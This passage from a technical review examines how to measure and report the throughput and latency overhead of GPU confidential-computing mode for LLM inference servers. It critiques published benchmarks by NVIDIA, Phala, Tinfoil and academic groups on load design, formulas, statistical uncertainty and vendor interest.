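Researchers disagree about whether to test language models with open-loop or closed-loop load. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) requires open-loop tests for claims about capacity, because an overloaded server in a closed-loop test delays new requests, which makes its worst response times look healthy. *LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) recommends closed-loop tests with pauses, because chatbot users read an answer before they reply. Real users arrive independently, as in an open-loop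 test, but then send several messages in turn, as in a closed-loop test. Schroeder and colleagues call this a partly open system.

The two methods measure different kinds of overhead. A closed-loop test with many users and no pauses finds the server's maximum throughput. The tester adds users until throughput stops rising, a point called saturation. A fixed-rate test below saturation measures the delay users would notice at a given level of demand.

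That delay depends heavily on how close the server is to saturation. Suppose a server can handle 10 requests per second with CC off and 9 with CC on, a 10% loss. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one request served at a time, the average response time is 1 / (capacity − arrival rate).

| Arrivals per second | Response time, CC off | Response time, CC on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
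| 2 | 0.125 s | 0.143 s | 14% |
| 5 | 0.20 s | 0.25 s | 25% |
| 8 | 0.50 s | 1.00 s | 100% |
| 9.5 | 2.00 s | Grows without limit | No fixed value |

A language model server handles many requests together, so its numbers would differ, but the effect would go in the same direction. Park and Thans found that the response-time overhead was often twice the throughput loss they had measured without a queue.

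A tester can measure the highest request rate at which the server still meets a latency limit, which avoids having to pick an arbitrary rate. *Here is a GIFT* uses this measure. Under the same latency limit, its system handled 7% fewer requests than an unprotected server and 4% fewer than a server with only CC mode, so CC mode alone accounts for about 3%.

The load generator can run out of capacity. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which vLLM's benchmarking tool sent only 146 requests per second against a target of 1,000. A tool that spread the work over several processes reached the full rate. Tests of large models rarely need such a high rate, but a test of a small, fast model might. If the generator is the limit in both arms, the two arms will appear equally fast.

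### A rate too low to show lost capacity

Yin and Wang sent 1.19 requests per second to a B300 running GPT-OSS-120B. It produced 1,193 tokens per second with confidential computing off and 1,180 with it on, a difference of 1.1%. Each request needed about 1,000 tokens, so the server was keeping up with the requests in both cases.

This result gives almost no information about capacity. On the same kind of GPU, Yin and Wang measured more than 5,000 tokens per second for two other mixture-of-experts models. If GPT-OSS-120B could also reach 5,000 with CC off, and CC mode cut that in half, a test at this rate would still show hardly any loss. Yin and Wang note that the low rate hides the overhead. The result is useful to an operator who expects about one request per second per GPU and has no plans to grow, but that operator would also need the response times.

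### A rate too high to measure latency

Wang and colleagues appear to have made the opposite error, sending requests faster than the system could serve them. In their fixed-rate test on an H100, they sent 10 requests per second to Mistral-7B and 5 per second to Qwen3-30B-A3B. In their closed-loop test, the same models peaked at about 1.5 and 1.0 requests per second.

The published averages are enough to estimate how many requests per second the servers completed in the fixed-rate test. With CC off, Mistral-7B had an average TTFT of 279.56 seconds and an average total latency of 314.72 seconds, so generating an answer took about 35 seconds. At 28.5 tokens per second, that is about 1,000 tokens per request. The whole server produced 1,459 tokens per second, or about 1.46 requests per second. The other three runs give similar results.

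| | Mistral-7B, CC off | Mistral-7B, CC on | Qwen3-30B, CC off | Qwen3-30B, CC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent per second | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Latency minus TTFT | 35.2 s | 40.4 s | 19.9 s | 22.8 s |
| Tokens/s for each request | 28.5 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 43.9 |
| Tokens per request (inferred) | 1,002 | 1,017 | 999 | 1,001 |
| Tokens/s for the whole server | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |
| Requests completed per second (inferred) | 1.46 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
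| Closed-loop peak, requests/s | 1.54 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.84 |

The inferred rates are close to the closed-loop peaks, so all four servers were probably saturated, with requests arriving five to eight times faster than the servers could finish them. This is an inference from Wang and colleagues' numbers, and they don't describe the test this way.

If 10 requests arrived and 1.46 completed each second, the queue grew by more than eight requests every second. The TTFT of 280 seconds is then almost entirely time spent in the queue, and it depends on how long the test ran. The average wait in a run of *n* requests would be about *n*/2 × (1/1.46 − 1/10) seconds, which for 1,000 requests is 293 seconds, close to the reported figure. Also assuming 1,000 requests, the same formula gives 360 seconds for the protected Mistral run, where Wang and colleagues report 341, and 403 and 510 for the Qwen runs,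 where they report 395 and 504. The runs were therefore probably about 1,000 requests long, and 2,000 requests would have roughly doubled every TTFT.

The reported increases in TTFT, 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen, then mostly restate the loss of throughput. They don't show how much longer a user would wait for a first token on a server with spare capacity. The throughput results survive, because an overloaded server does run at its maximum. Using the closed-loop peaks, CC mode cost 14% of capacity for Mistral and 17% for Qwen. (The larger gaps that Wang and colleagues report come from dividing by the protected throughput.)

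In their closed-loop test, the measured overhead also depended heavily on the load. With 32 concurrent requests, Qwen's median TTFT was 20.8 seconds with CC on and 2.9 seconds with CC off, a sevenfold difference. At 40 and 50 requests, the difference was only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues explain that the protected server was already saturated at 32 requests, while the unprotected one kept improving until about 40. They exclude the 32-request result from their estimate of steady overhead.

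Throughput at 32 requests was 0.84 requests per second with CC on and 0.97 with CC off. With 32 requests always in progress, the average total latency must have been about 38 and 33 seconds, an increase of only 15%. The median TTFT may exaggerate the change, because it jumps from almost no wait to a long one when the share of requests that have to queue passes half. In the same test, Mistral's median TTFT was 19 to 23% lower in CC mode at 32 and 48 requests, although throughput was lower too. A TTFT comparison should therefore include the throughput of both arms, and preferably the full distribution of waiting times.

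### Model swapping, loading and start-up

All the tests so far kept one model in GPU memory, but Martínez Ibarra and colleagues swapped three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in and out of their H100. Each model had its own queue of requests, and the scheduler decided when to swap. Each test lasted 20 minutes, with answers of 50 tokens and deadlines of 40, 60 or 80 seconds. Requests arrived in one of three patterns, all with the same average rate: steady but irregular, in bursts, or gradually rising and falling.

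Throughput was 45 to 70% higher with CC off, so turning CC on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests at the same speed in both modes. The loss came from loading models, which took much longer with CC on and accounted for most of the time the GPU wasn't answering requests.

| Deadline | Requests answered in time, CC off | Requests answered in time, CC on |
|---|---|---|
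| 40 s | 70% | 50% |
| 60 s | 85% | 70% |
| 80 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |

How much of this a customer notices depends on their deadline. A customer who needs an answer within 40 seconds would get much worse service, while one who can wait 80 seconds might notice no difference.

These results also depend on the loading software. Yin and Wang cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B into a protected B300 from 287 seconds to 57 by using eight threads, to 36 with a faster loader, and to 8.4 with their own loader, which copies through several CUDA contexts prepared in advance. The 34-fold slowdown in loading that their abstract describes is the ratio of 287 to 8.4 seconds, both from protected runs. It therefore measures the benefit of a better loader, not the overhead of CC mode.

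Similar losses arise when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory and the server has to fetch parts of it during every answer. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports a throughput loss of up to 88.2% for OPT-66B on an 80 GB GPU. A server can also move its KV cache, the saved results of processing earlier tokens, to CPU memory and fetch it when a user returns. Park and Thans found that in CC mode, a request could take up to 50% longer if the server fetched the cache than if it recomputed it. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang cut TTFT from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds by saving only the parts of the cache that the server had already needed at least twice.

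Whether loading belongs in the overhead depends on how often it happens. Suppose CC mode adds 200 seconds to each load. A server that loads once a week then loses 0.03% of its time, one that reloads every hour loses nearly 6%, and one that reloads every ten minutes loses a third. A tester who doesn't know how often the customer reloads should leave loading out of the steady-state figure and publish the load time for each arm in seconds, so that readers can calculate the loss for their own servers.

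The importance of boot and attestation time also depends on how long the virtual machine runs. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds to attest both a TDX virtual machine and its H200. They ran the verifying service on the same host, stored Intel's certificates in advance and skipped some checks, so a real customer should expect a longer wait. That wait is still trivial for a server that runs for days, but if a service starts a new virtual machine for each job, the tester should time everything from the start command to the first answer.

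### A representative set of workloads

The best starting point is a record of the service's own traffic, including prompt and answer lengths, arrival times, and how often users continue a conversation. Averages aren't enough because requests can vary widely. Upadhyaya and Mishra cite a study of a million ChatGPT conversations in which most traffic came from multi-turn conversations and a few prompts were far longer than the rest. Later turns affect overhead because each one includes the earlier conversation, which lengthens the prompt and fills the KV cache.

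A tester without such records can cover the main sources of loss with a small set:

| Workload | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One request at a time, short prompt | Delays at every decode step, usually the worst case for unadapted software |
| Short answers at high concurrency | Delays for every request, usually the worst case for adapted software |
| Long prompts with short answers, such as document summaries | Prefill, and exchanges between GPUs |
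| The expected mix of lengths, at saturation | Lost capacity |
| The expected mix of lengths, at fixed rates below saturation | Delay that users notice |
| A cold start, and a model swap if the service does them | Loading, booting and attestation |

The fixed rates should be based on the protected server's peak, because that server saturates first. For Mistral-7B in the test by Wang and colleagues, that peak was 1.32 requests per second, so rates of about 0.7 and 1.1 would have shown the delay at moderate and heavy load while both servers kept up. The tester can confirm that both are keeping up by checking that each server completes requests as fast as they arrive and that TTFT is no longer at the end of the run than in the middle.

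Each run also has to last long enough to get past the first minutes. Liu warns that a server performs better during this period because its KV cache hasn't filled and it hasn't had to interrupt any requests to free memory. Liu also asks for the 99th percentile of latency, the delay that only one request in a hundred exceeds, since service agreements usually set limits on the slowest requests.

The tester should run these tests with the features that the service will use, such as speculative decoding or moving the KV cache to CPU memory, and then do a second run to show the effect of turning them off. If the performance loss differs greatly between workloads, the tester should publish the result for each workload with its share of the expected traffic. A company that summarizes documents or runs a chatbot can then use the results that apply to it.

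## Calculating the overhead and its uncertainty

After running both arms, a tester must turn two sets of measurements into one overhead figure. The same two speeds can give an overhead of 33% or 50%, depending on the formula. Repeating an identical test can also change the result by a few percentage points, which may be more than the entire overhead of a well-tuned server.

### Three formulas for one slowdown

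The formulas are easiest to compare on one result. When Asad and Grunseid served eight requests at once with vLLM on a B200, CC mode cut throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each decode step produces eight tokens, so its duration rose from 4.515 to 6.785 milliseconds.

| Figure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput loss | (1,772 − 1,179) / 1,772 | 33% |
| Latency increase | (6.785 − 4.515) / 4.515 | 50% |
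| Slowdown factor | 6.785 / 4.515, or 1,772 / 1,179 | 1.50 |

If latency and throughput are exact inverses, a latency increase of r corresponds to a throughput loss of r / (1 + r), and a throughput loss of L corresponds to a latency increase of L / (1 − L). A 50% increase in latency is therefore a throughput loss of 0.50 / 1.50, or 33%. The two figures are close for small effects, since a 5% increase in latency is a 4.8% loss of throughput. But a 100% increase is a 50% loss, and a 300% increase is a 75% loss. Throughput can't fall by more than 100%, so any published overhead above 100% comes from a different formula.

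Measured delays and throughputs are only roughly inverse, because TPOT leaves out prefill, queueing and the start and end of a run. In Yin and Wang's B300 test of scheduling modes, TPOT rose by 31.6% with the default settings. The formula converts this to a throughput loss of 24.0%, but the measured loss was 21.5%. The formula can also underestimate the loss. For Qwen3-8B with 64 concurrent requests, Asad and Grunseid report 51% longer TPOT and 58% longer TTFT. Throughput fell by 38.9%, which corresponds to a 64% slowdown, so the protected server must have lost time that neither average includes. A tester who has measured both throughput and delay should publish both instead of converting one into the other.

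### Dividing by the protected speed

To calculate overhead, Wang and colleagues divide by the baseline for delays but by the protected speed for throughput. They state both formulas, but their abstract says that throughput "drops by" the resulting percentages, which would be correct only if they had divided by the baseline.

| Model | CC off, tokens/s | CC on, tokens/s | Difference divided by CC on | Difference divided by CC off |
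|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,458.65 | 1,239.26 | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 993.80 | 820.31 | 21.1% | 17.5% |

The larger figure is useful for planning capacity. An operator who wants to replace 100 unprotected Mistral servers with protected ones needs 17.7% more of them, or 118. Adding only 15% would give 115 protected servers that do the work of 98 unprotected ones. The paper's advice to reserve 15 to 25% of additional capacity makes sense when read this way. But comparing 17.7% with another study's throughput loss would make the H100's performance look worse than it was.

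Averaging percentages from several workloads causes a similar error. In the answer-length test on eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found losses of 14.4%, 10.1%, 7.0% and 1.1%, which average 8.2%. The shortest answers had the largest loss but took the least time. If a service received equal numbers of the four kinds of request, the server would need about 1,584 milliseconds for one of each with CC off and 1,673 with CC on, a throughput loss of 5.3%. The tester should add up the times in each arm before calculating the percentage.

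### Checking units against each other

A reader can often catch a wrong unit or label by multiplying two published numbers. Zhu and colleagues list an inter-token latency of 1.67 seconds and a speed of 123.3 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on a protected H100, but at that speed a token takes 8.1 milliseconds.

The latency is about 206 times too long, and the ratio is almost the same with CC off. For Phi-3 the ratio is about 250 in both modes, and for Llama 3.1 70B it is about 236. Confusing seconds with milliseconds would give a ratio of 1,000. Ratios in the low hundreds are consistent with answer lengths in tokens, so the column probably contains the time to generate a whole answer. The percentage overhead is still about right, since the published latency increase is 7.67% and the two token speeds imply 7.35%. But using the 1.67 seconds in a capacity plan would introduce an error of a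 factor of about 200. The paper's text also lists Phi-3's speed as about 6 tokens per second, while its results list 66.6 and 69.8.

Sometimes the check confirms a number that looks wrong. Wang and colleagues report an average TTFT of 280 seconds for Mistral-7B, which looks like a mistake for 280 milliseconds. But if their times were in milliseconds, the published token speed would imply only one token per answer. So the times are in seconds, and the long TTFT was due to queueing.

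### Means, medians and the slowest requests

The mean and the median of the same run can give different overheads. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wang and colleagues found that CC mode raised the mean TTFT by 27.8% and the median by 29.7%. Neither is more correct, but using the mean for one arm or model and the median for another would add an error of about two percentage points.

Means and medians also hide the slowest requests. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing the whole distribution of delays, or at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. In one of its tests, speculative decoding cut the median TPOT by a factor of 1.3 but raised the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.16, so a reader who saw only the median would miss that some users got slower answers. The H100 study by Wang and colleagues gives only means and medians,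 as its limitations section acknowledges, so it can't show whether CC mode delays every request a little or a few requests a lot.

TPOT is an average over one answer, so two servers can have the same TPOT even though one produces tokens steadily and the other stops for seconds at a time. Dividing a request's total time by its number of tokens also obscures the wait before the first token. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two users who each wait 10 seconds before their answers start, after which tokens arrive every 20 milliseconds. The result is 1.02 seconds per token for the user with a 10-token answer and 0.03 for the user with a 1,000-token answer.

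Measuring a high percentile reliably requires many requests. In a run of 200 requests, the two or three slowest determine the 99th percentile, so the measured value will vary a lot from run to run.

### When the measurement starts and stops

Yin and Wang published four pairs of results for Qwen3.6-27B on one B300, with losses from 13% to 26%. The last column, calculated from the throughputs, shows how much longer the protected server took to produce 1,000 tokens.

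| Part of the paper | CC off, tokens/s | CC on, tokens/s | Loss | Added time per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of several models | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13.0% | 45 ms |
| Test of scheduling modes | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% | 61 ms |
| Series with rising concurrency, at 128 requests | 4,653 | 3,629 | 22.0% | 61 ms |
| Profile of a warm server | 5,070 | 3,729 | 26.4% | 71 ms |

They attribute the gap between 13% and 26% to a difference in configuration and to the measurement window, the period over which a tester counts tokens. The 13% figure is an average over the whole benchmark, including start-up, while the 26% figure covers only a server that has already warmed up. Start-up takes time with or without the TEE, so including it makes the delay the TEE adds a smaller share of the total.

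The window can't explain the whole difference, though. If start-up took equally long in both arms, including it in the window would lower the percentage but leave the added time per token unchanged. The added time rose from 45 to 71 milliseconds, so the change in configuration or ordinary noise must account for the rest.

The two middle rows show why pairs should be kept together. The protected and baseline runs were both 2 to 3% faster in the second of these tests, yet the losses agree to within half a percentage point, because whatever sped up one run also sped up the other. Mixing the pairs would badly distort the result. Comparing the slowest protected result with the fastest baseline gives a loss of 43%, while comparing the fastest protected result with the slowest baseline makes CC mode look 13% faster than no protection.

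Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) define the measurement window in a way that other testers can follow. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, they tested 17 models on small desktop machines without TEEs. Before measuring, they ran each server under load for at least 120 seconds and until every simulated user had received one answer. The window then lasted at least 600 seconds, and longer if fewer than 20 requests had started in it. To calculate throughput, they counted every token that arrived during the window. To measure latency, they followed each request that started in the window until it finished, and kept the load constant so that the final requests wouldn't run on a less busy server and look unusually fast.

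A CC comparison needs a long warm-up because first-time work, such as setting up bounce buffers, can take longer with CC on. If start-up time matters to the service, the tester should measure it separately.

### How much repeated runs differ

Asad and Grunseid tested one configuration four times: MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 concurrent requests.

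| Test | CC off, tokens/s | CC on, tokens/s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, in the concurrency series | 2,571.5 | 2,449.3 | 4.8% |
| Single pass, in the answer-length series | 2,530.7 | 2,504.0 | 1.1% |
| Median of five runs, first session | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| Median of five runs, second session | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% |

Across the four tests, neither arm's speed varied by more than 2.5%, but the calculated loss varied more than fourfold. Subtracting two similar numbers leaves a small difference that contains the noise of both. If single runs in each arm have a standard deviation of σ (their typical distance from the average), the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ.

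The standard deviation in each arm was under 2%. If it were 2%, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, and about one pair in seven would show a negative overhead even if the true overhead were 3%. We would therefore expect single runs to produce small negative overheads like those in the same concurrency series.

Noise grows sharply as a server approaches saturation. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) repeated each test three times, changing only the random seed. At low request rates, the median TTFT typically varied by about 1% with SGLang and 8% with vLLM. Near saturation, three vLLM runs gave medians of 3.0, 3.3 and 10.1 seconds, and three SGLang runs gave 6.2, 29.3 and 4.8 seconds. CC mode lowers the rate at which a server saturates, so at some rates only the protected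 arm will be in this unstable region. Using the same list of seeds in both arms at least gives them the same requests.

Pass-or-fail measures have a similar weakness. Bhimani and colleagues counted the requests that met a latency limit. When the typical latency was close to the limit, a tiny change could drop the count to zero. The count's standard deviation reached 173% of its average in the worst case, compared with 10% for throughput.

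### Negative overheads

Zhu and colleagues report several negative overheads for Llama 3.1 70B on the H100, from −0.13% to −0.41%, and attribute them to "precision loss". If they mean rounding, the effect is far too small to explain these results. They give the token speeds as 2.4822 with CC on and 2.4789 with CC off, and rounding to four decimal places could change the overhead by at most about 0.004 percentage points.

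Variation between runs is a more likely explanation. The paper mentions no repeats and gives no error bars, so we can't calculate its size. If each arm had a standard deviation of only 0.4%, which would be good for a language model server, a single pair of runs showing −0.13% would be compatible with any true value between about −1.2% and +1.0%. The result is good evidence that the loss on that slow server was small, but not that it was zero.

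A tester should publish negative overheads as measured. Replacing them with zero or leaving them out makes the average overhead too high, because the errors that raise it are still included.

### What counts as a run

The measured standard deviation depends on what the tester repeats. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found that throughput varied by only about 0.3%, but it ran all its tests on one server process without restarting it. Bhimani and colleagues restarted the server for each of their three repeats and usually found little more variation, with a median of 0.4%. In 7 of their 282 test configurations, however, two launches agreed to within 0.4% and the third differed by 9 to 19%. A tester who measured only one of those outlying launches could repeat the test many times without restarting the server and get consistent but wrong results.

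Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, argue that testers must repeat a computer benchmark at the highest level where random variation enters. For a protected server, that level is usually the boot of the confidential VM. Memory placement and the autotuner's choices can change with each boot, so ten thousand requests after one boot still count as a single run.

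Cloud testers may also have to repeat their measurements on several rented instances of each type, because two cloud VMs of the same type can differ in speed, according to *The Early Microbenchmark Catches the Bug* (2023). Wang and colleagues describe their two arms as running on the same class of hardware, which leaves open whether they ran on the same machine. If they didn't, part of the gap could be a difference between two H100 servers, and their three trials per setting would not reveal it.

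### How many runs each arm needs

The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has one of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference δ in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, δ has to be about 2.8 times that standard error. Solving for n gives a common rule of thumb:

runs per arm ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

The exact factor is 15.7, which the table uses.

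| Standard deviation of a run | To detect a 1% difference | To detect a 2% difference | To detect a 5% difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2% | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 5% | 393 | 99 | 16 |

The rule assumes independent runs, equal noise in both arms, roughly bell-shaped variation and a standard deviation known in advance. The last assumption fails when n is small, because a tester can't estimate noise from one or two runs. The smallest numbers in the table are therefore too low. Five runs per arm is a sensible minimum, though Kalibera and Jones call even three or five suspiciously few.

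Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, so reducing the noise is usually more efficient than adding runs. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) cut the average variation of median TTFT on an unprotected A100 from 15.2% to 2.2%. By the formula, this reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of almost 50. In their final procedure, they ran tests one after another with 10-second gaps, excluded a 30-second warm-up from each, and restarted the server whenever the prompt length changed. They introduced these controls in cumulative stages, so we can't tell from the experiment which one helped most.

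### The order of the runs

A machine's speed can drift during a test, for instance as it warms up or as other customers' loads change. Suppose each run is one percentage point slower than the one before. Two baseline runs followed by two protected runs would then show a loss of about 2% even if protection had no effect. Running the tests in the order baseline, protected, protected, baseline cancels this drift.

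Asad and Grunseid ran all their multi-GPU tests with CC on and then all of them with CC off, so any drift between the two blocks became part of the measured overhead. Bhimani and colleagues instead rotated the order of the setups they were comparing. Testers can also randomize the order before each round, as *Increasing Efficiency and Result Reliability of Continuous Benchmarking for FaaS Applications* (2024) describes for cloud software.

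Alternating CC modes between runs adds only modest time. Each switch requires resetting the GPU and restarting the VM, but a careful tester reboots between runs anyway to clear stale GPU state.

Running both arms at the same time would remove drift, but it suits TEEs poorly. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) runs two versions of a program together on one machine, so that any interference affects both. The method may not help when the two programs have different bottlenecks, and CC mode often moves the bottleneck from the GPU to the CPU. The two arms would also compete for the same processor.

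### Confidence intervals

Kalibera and Jones examined 90 computer science papers from 2011 that measured running times, and 71 of them did not address uncertainty at all. They recommend giving a confidence interval for the ratio between the two systems being compared, because readers want to know that ratio. A result would then read "a loss of 5.5% ± 2.5%, with 95% confidence".

For small overheads and equal numbers of runs, a good approximation is:

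half-width ≈ t × √((s_off² + s_on²) / n)

s_off and s_on are the standard deviations of the two arms, each as a percentage of that arm's average, and n is the number of runs per arm. The factor t comes from statistical tables and is about 2.3 for five runs per arm and 2.1 for ten.

With five runs and a standard deviation of 2% in each arm, the half-width is 2.9 points, so the two B200 sessions would give overheads of 3.6% ± 2.9 and 2.8% ± 2.9. The true intervals may be narrower because 2% is an upper limit, although medians of five runs are somewhat noisier than means. The sessions agree well, and pooling them gives roughly 3.2% ± 1.9, which supports the paper's claim of a low single-digit overhead. Support is much weaker for its claim that using four GPUs instead of eight cuts the overhead from about 3% to 1.5%, because noise of this size could produce the whole difference.

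The approximation works less well when results are lopsided or fall into separate clusters, as the odd server launches do. Kalibera and Jones also describe the bootstrap, which doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution:

1. From the n baseline runs, draw n at random, allowing repeats. Do the same for the protected runs.
2. Calculate the throughput loss from the two averages.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the results.
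4. Take the range that contains the middle 95%.

If each server launch produced several measurements, the tester resamples launches first and then measurements within each launch. With only five runs, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. An unusual launch is worth investigating before the tester chooses a median, which can hide its effect. If such launches happen more often with CC on, they are part of the overhead.

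The 95% intervals for the protected and unprotected runs can overlap slightly even when the interval for the overhead excludes zero, so overlapping error bars don't establish that there is no difference. An overhead interval that includes zero doesn't establish that protection adds no overhead, either. To claim an overhead below 1%, a tester needs an interval whose upper end is below 1%.

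## Judging figures from vendors, providers and independent researchers

A confidence interval accounts only for the noise between runs, not for the tester's choice of model, software or headline figure. Most of the groups that have measured CC mode earn money from it.

### Who ran the tests

NVIDIA makes the GPUs. Phala, Tinfoil and Confidential.ai sell computing that runs on them in CC mode. According to Phala's *Confidential AI Models*, the company offers access to language models inside TEEs. Phala also rents out protected GPUs, starting at $4.40 an hour for an H200 and $8.20 for a B300. A customer who needs the work of one unprotected B300 would pay $8.28 an hour if the overhead of CC mode reduced throughput by 1%, and $11.08 if it reduced throughput by 26%.

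Both Phala studies had outside help. Zhu and colleagues thank io.net and the IOG Foundation for a grant, and the GPU cloud provider Engage Stack for hardware and technical support. One of the five authors worked at io.net. Yin and Wang borrowed their Blackwell servers from the manufacturer Supermicro. Supermicro has its own stake in the results, because it advertises confidential computing on its B300 systems in *Secure AI*.

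Verma and Drean are two of the founders of Tinfoil, which runs every model it serves inside a TEE and so bears the overhead itself. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, writes that Drean worked at Microsoft Research and NVIDIA on the technologies underlying Tinfoil. In their article, Verma and Drean name Meta, Workshop Labs and Pour Demain as partners in earlier Hopper measurements, but do not say who supplied the servers for the new ones.

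Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. On GitHub, the company goes by Confidential and offers to run customers' inference, training and AI agents in TEEs, so the two measured the kind of service their employer sells. Their paper has no funding statement.

Anonym, the Mozilla subsidiary, makes privacy-protecting tools for advertisers and tested CC mode as a Google Cloud customer. Wang and colleagues set out to learn how much extra capacity such a customer should reserve. They name no funder either. Anonym handles other people's data, so it may want confidential computing to look practical, but it has less to gain from a low overhead figure than a company that rents out protected GPUs.

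University groups have no such service to sell. Park and Thans worked at Virginia Tech and had a coauthor at MIT. But academics need interesting results to publish, and a large slowdown is more interesting than a small one. University researchers reported both the 41.6-fold slowdown in training and the 164,030-fold slowdown of a single GPU function, and neither figure describes an ordinary AI service.

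A reader who wants a second opinion on NVIDIA's figures will therefore often find one from a company that also profits when CC mode looks fast.

### NVIDIA's B300 test

NVIDIA tested one large mixture-of-experts model, Qwen 3.5 397B, with 8-bit weights on an HGX B300 server. It ran the model inside a virtual machine with 256 virtual CPUs and set each GPU's power limit to 1,100 watts. It served the model using SGLang with two patches for CC mode. Prompts had either 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, and every answer had 1,024. The baseline had CC off and didn't use SGLang's optional symmetric-memory setting.

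| Concurrent requests | Throughput loss, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput loss, 8,192-token prompts | TPOT change, 1,024-token prompts | TPOT change, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
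| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |

NVIDIA prints all these numbers with a minus sign, including the TPOT changes. Taken literally, a negative change in TPOT would mean that CC mode made tokens arrive faster, but NVIDIA probably used the sign to mean "worse". For long prompts, if the TPOT figures are read as increases, they match the increases calculated from the throughput losses to within about 0.1 percentage points.

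NVIDIA claims security "at 98% of performance" in the post's subtitle and inference performance of up to 98% of the unprotected level in its text. Neither claim matches the table well. The 14 throughput results range from 92.5% to 99% of unprotected throughput and average about 96%. Only two reached 98%. One of them, with four concurrent requests and short prompts, was exactly 98%, but NVIDIA doesn't explain how it chose the figure.

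Read charitably, the 98% figure describes what a well-tuned server can achieve under favorable conditions, which makes it a poor basis for a purchase. To match the performance of 1,000 unprotected GPUs, an operator would need about 20 extra GPUs at a 2% loss and about 81 extra at a 7.5% loss.

Omitting TTFT matters more than choosing 98%. NVIDIA says it collected median TTFT and introduces the table as a summary that includes it, but the table has no TTFT column. Throughput is not a substitute, because it can hide a large increase in TTFT. Suppose an answer takes about 10 seconds to generate and CC mode raises TTFT from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The user waits 50% longer for the first token, but the whole request takes only 1% longer. Zhu and colleagues measured a 25.6% increase in TTFT on an H200 for a model that lost only 6.2% of its token speed.

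NVIDIA also leaves out absolute speeds, so a reader can't check whether the baseline was slow. It reports no repeated runs and doesn't say how many GPUs shared the model. At 8 bits per weight, the model needs about 397 GB, so it must have run on at least two of the 288 GB GPUs. The overhead could be quite different on two GPUs than on eight.

Still, NVIDIA's post includes the evidence against its headline. It gives all 14 throughput results, including the 7.5%, along with a long list of software versions and the numbers of both patches. It also explains that small pieces of GPU work slow down most and that encrypted transfers have less bandwidth.

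Verma and Drean quote an earlier technical brief in which NVIDIA promised "nearly identical throughput" for Blackwell in CC mode, but they found no measurements behind the claim. NVIDIA had been more specific in its 2023 post introducing the H100 feature. There it listed which operations would slow down, gave a CPU-to-GPU bandwidth of roughly 4 gigabytes per second, and warned that programs doing little computation per byte of input would lose performance. But that post had no serving benchmark. Because "nearly identical" sets no limit on the loss, no measurement could clearly contradict it, though a 1% loss fits the phrase better than a 7.5% loss.

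### Does interest predict the number?

Commercial interest alone doesn't determine whether a source reports a low or high overhead, as Phala's results show. In September 2024, Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* reported an overhead below 5% for most typical queries. By November, Zhu and colleagues had added the H200 and raised the limit to 7%. In 2026, Yin and Wang reported losses of 13 to 27% on Blackwell. Hang Yin was an author of both the 2024 and 2026 papers, and Phala sold confidential computing throughout, so a change of interest can't explain the rise.

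Tinfoil doesn't fit the pattern either, since it published a 118% increase in time per output token (TPOT) for the type of service it sells. Differences in software explain more of the variation in results than the publisher's identity does. In the table below, "adapted" means the serving framework was changed to suit confidential computing (CC) mode. All the results are from Blackwell GPUs.

| Tester | Adapted software | Unadapted software |
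|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1.0–7.5% throughput loss | Not published |
| Asad and Grunseid | From no measurable loss to about 15% | 33–39% throughput loss, but about 2% for Nemotron, which can't overlap decode steps |
| Verma and Drean | TPOT up by as little as 1% | TPOT up by about 30% under heavy load and 118% at worst |
| Yin and Wang | 8–15% throughput loss with their own patch | 13–27% throughput loss in the headline results; 2.42-fold slowdown at worst |

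The companies' results differ much less from one another than the adapted results differ from the unadapted ones. The university study by Park and Thans fits this pattern. It found overheads of 1 to 13% with vLLM and 3 to 66% with SGLang, so its results could be quoted selectively to make the overhead look small or large.

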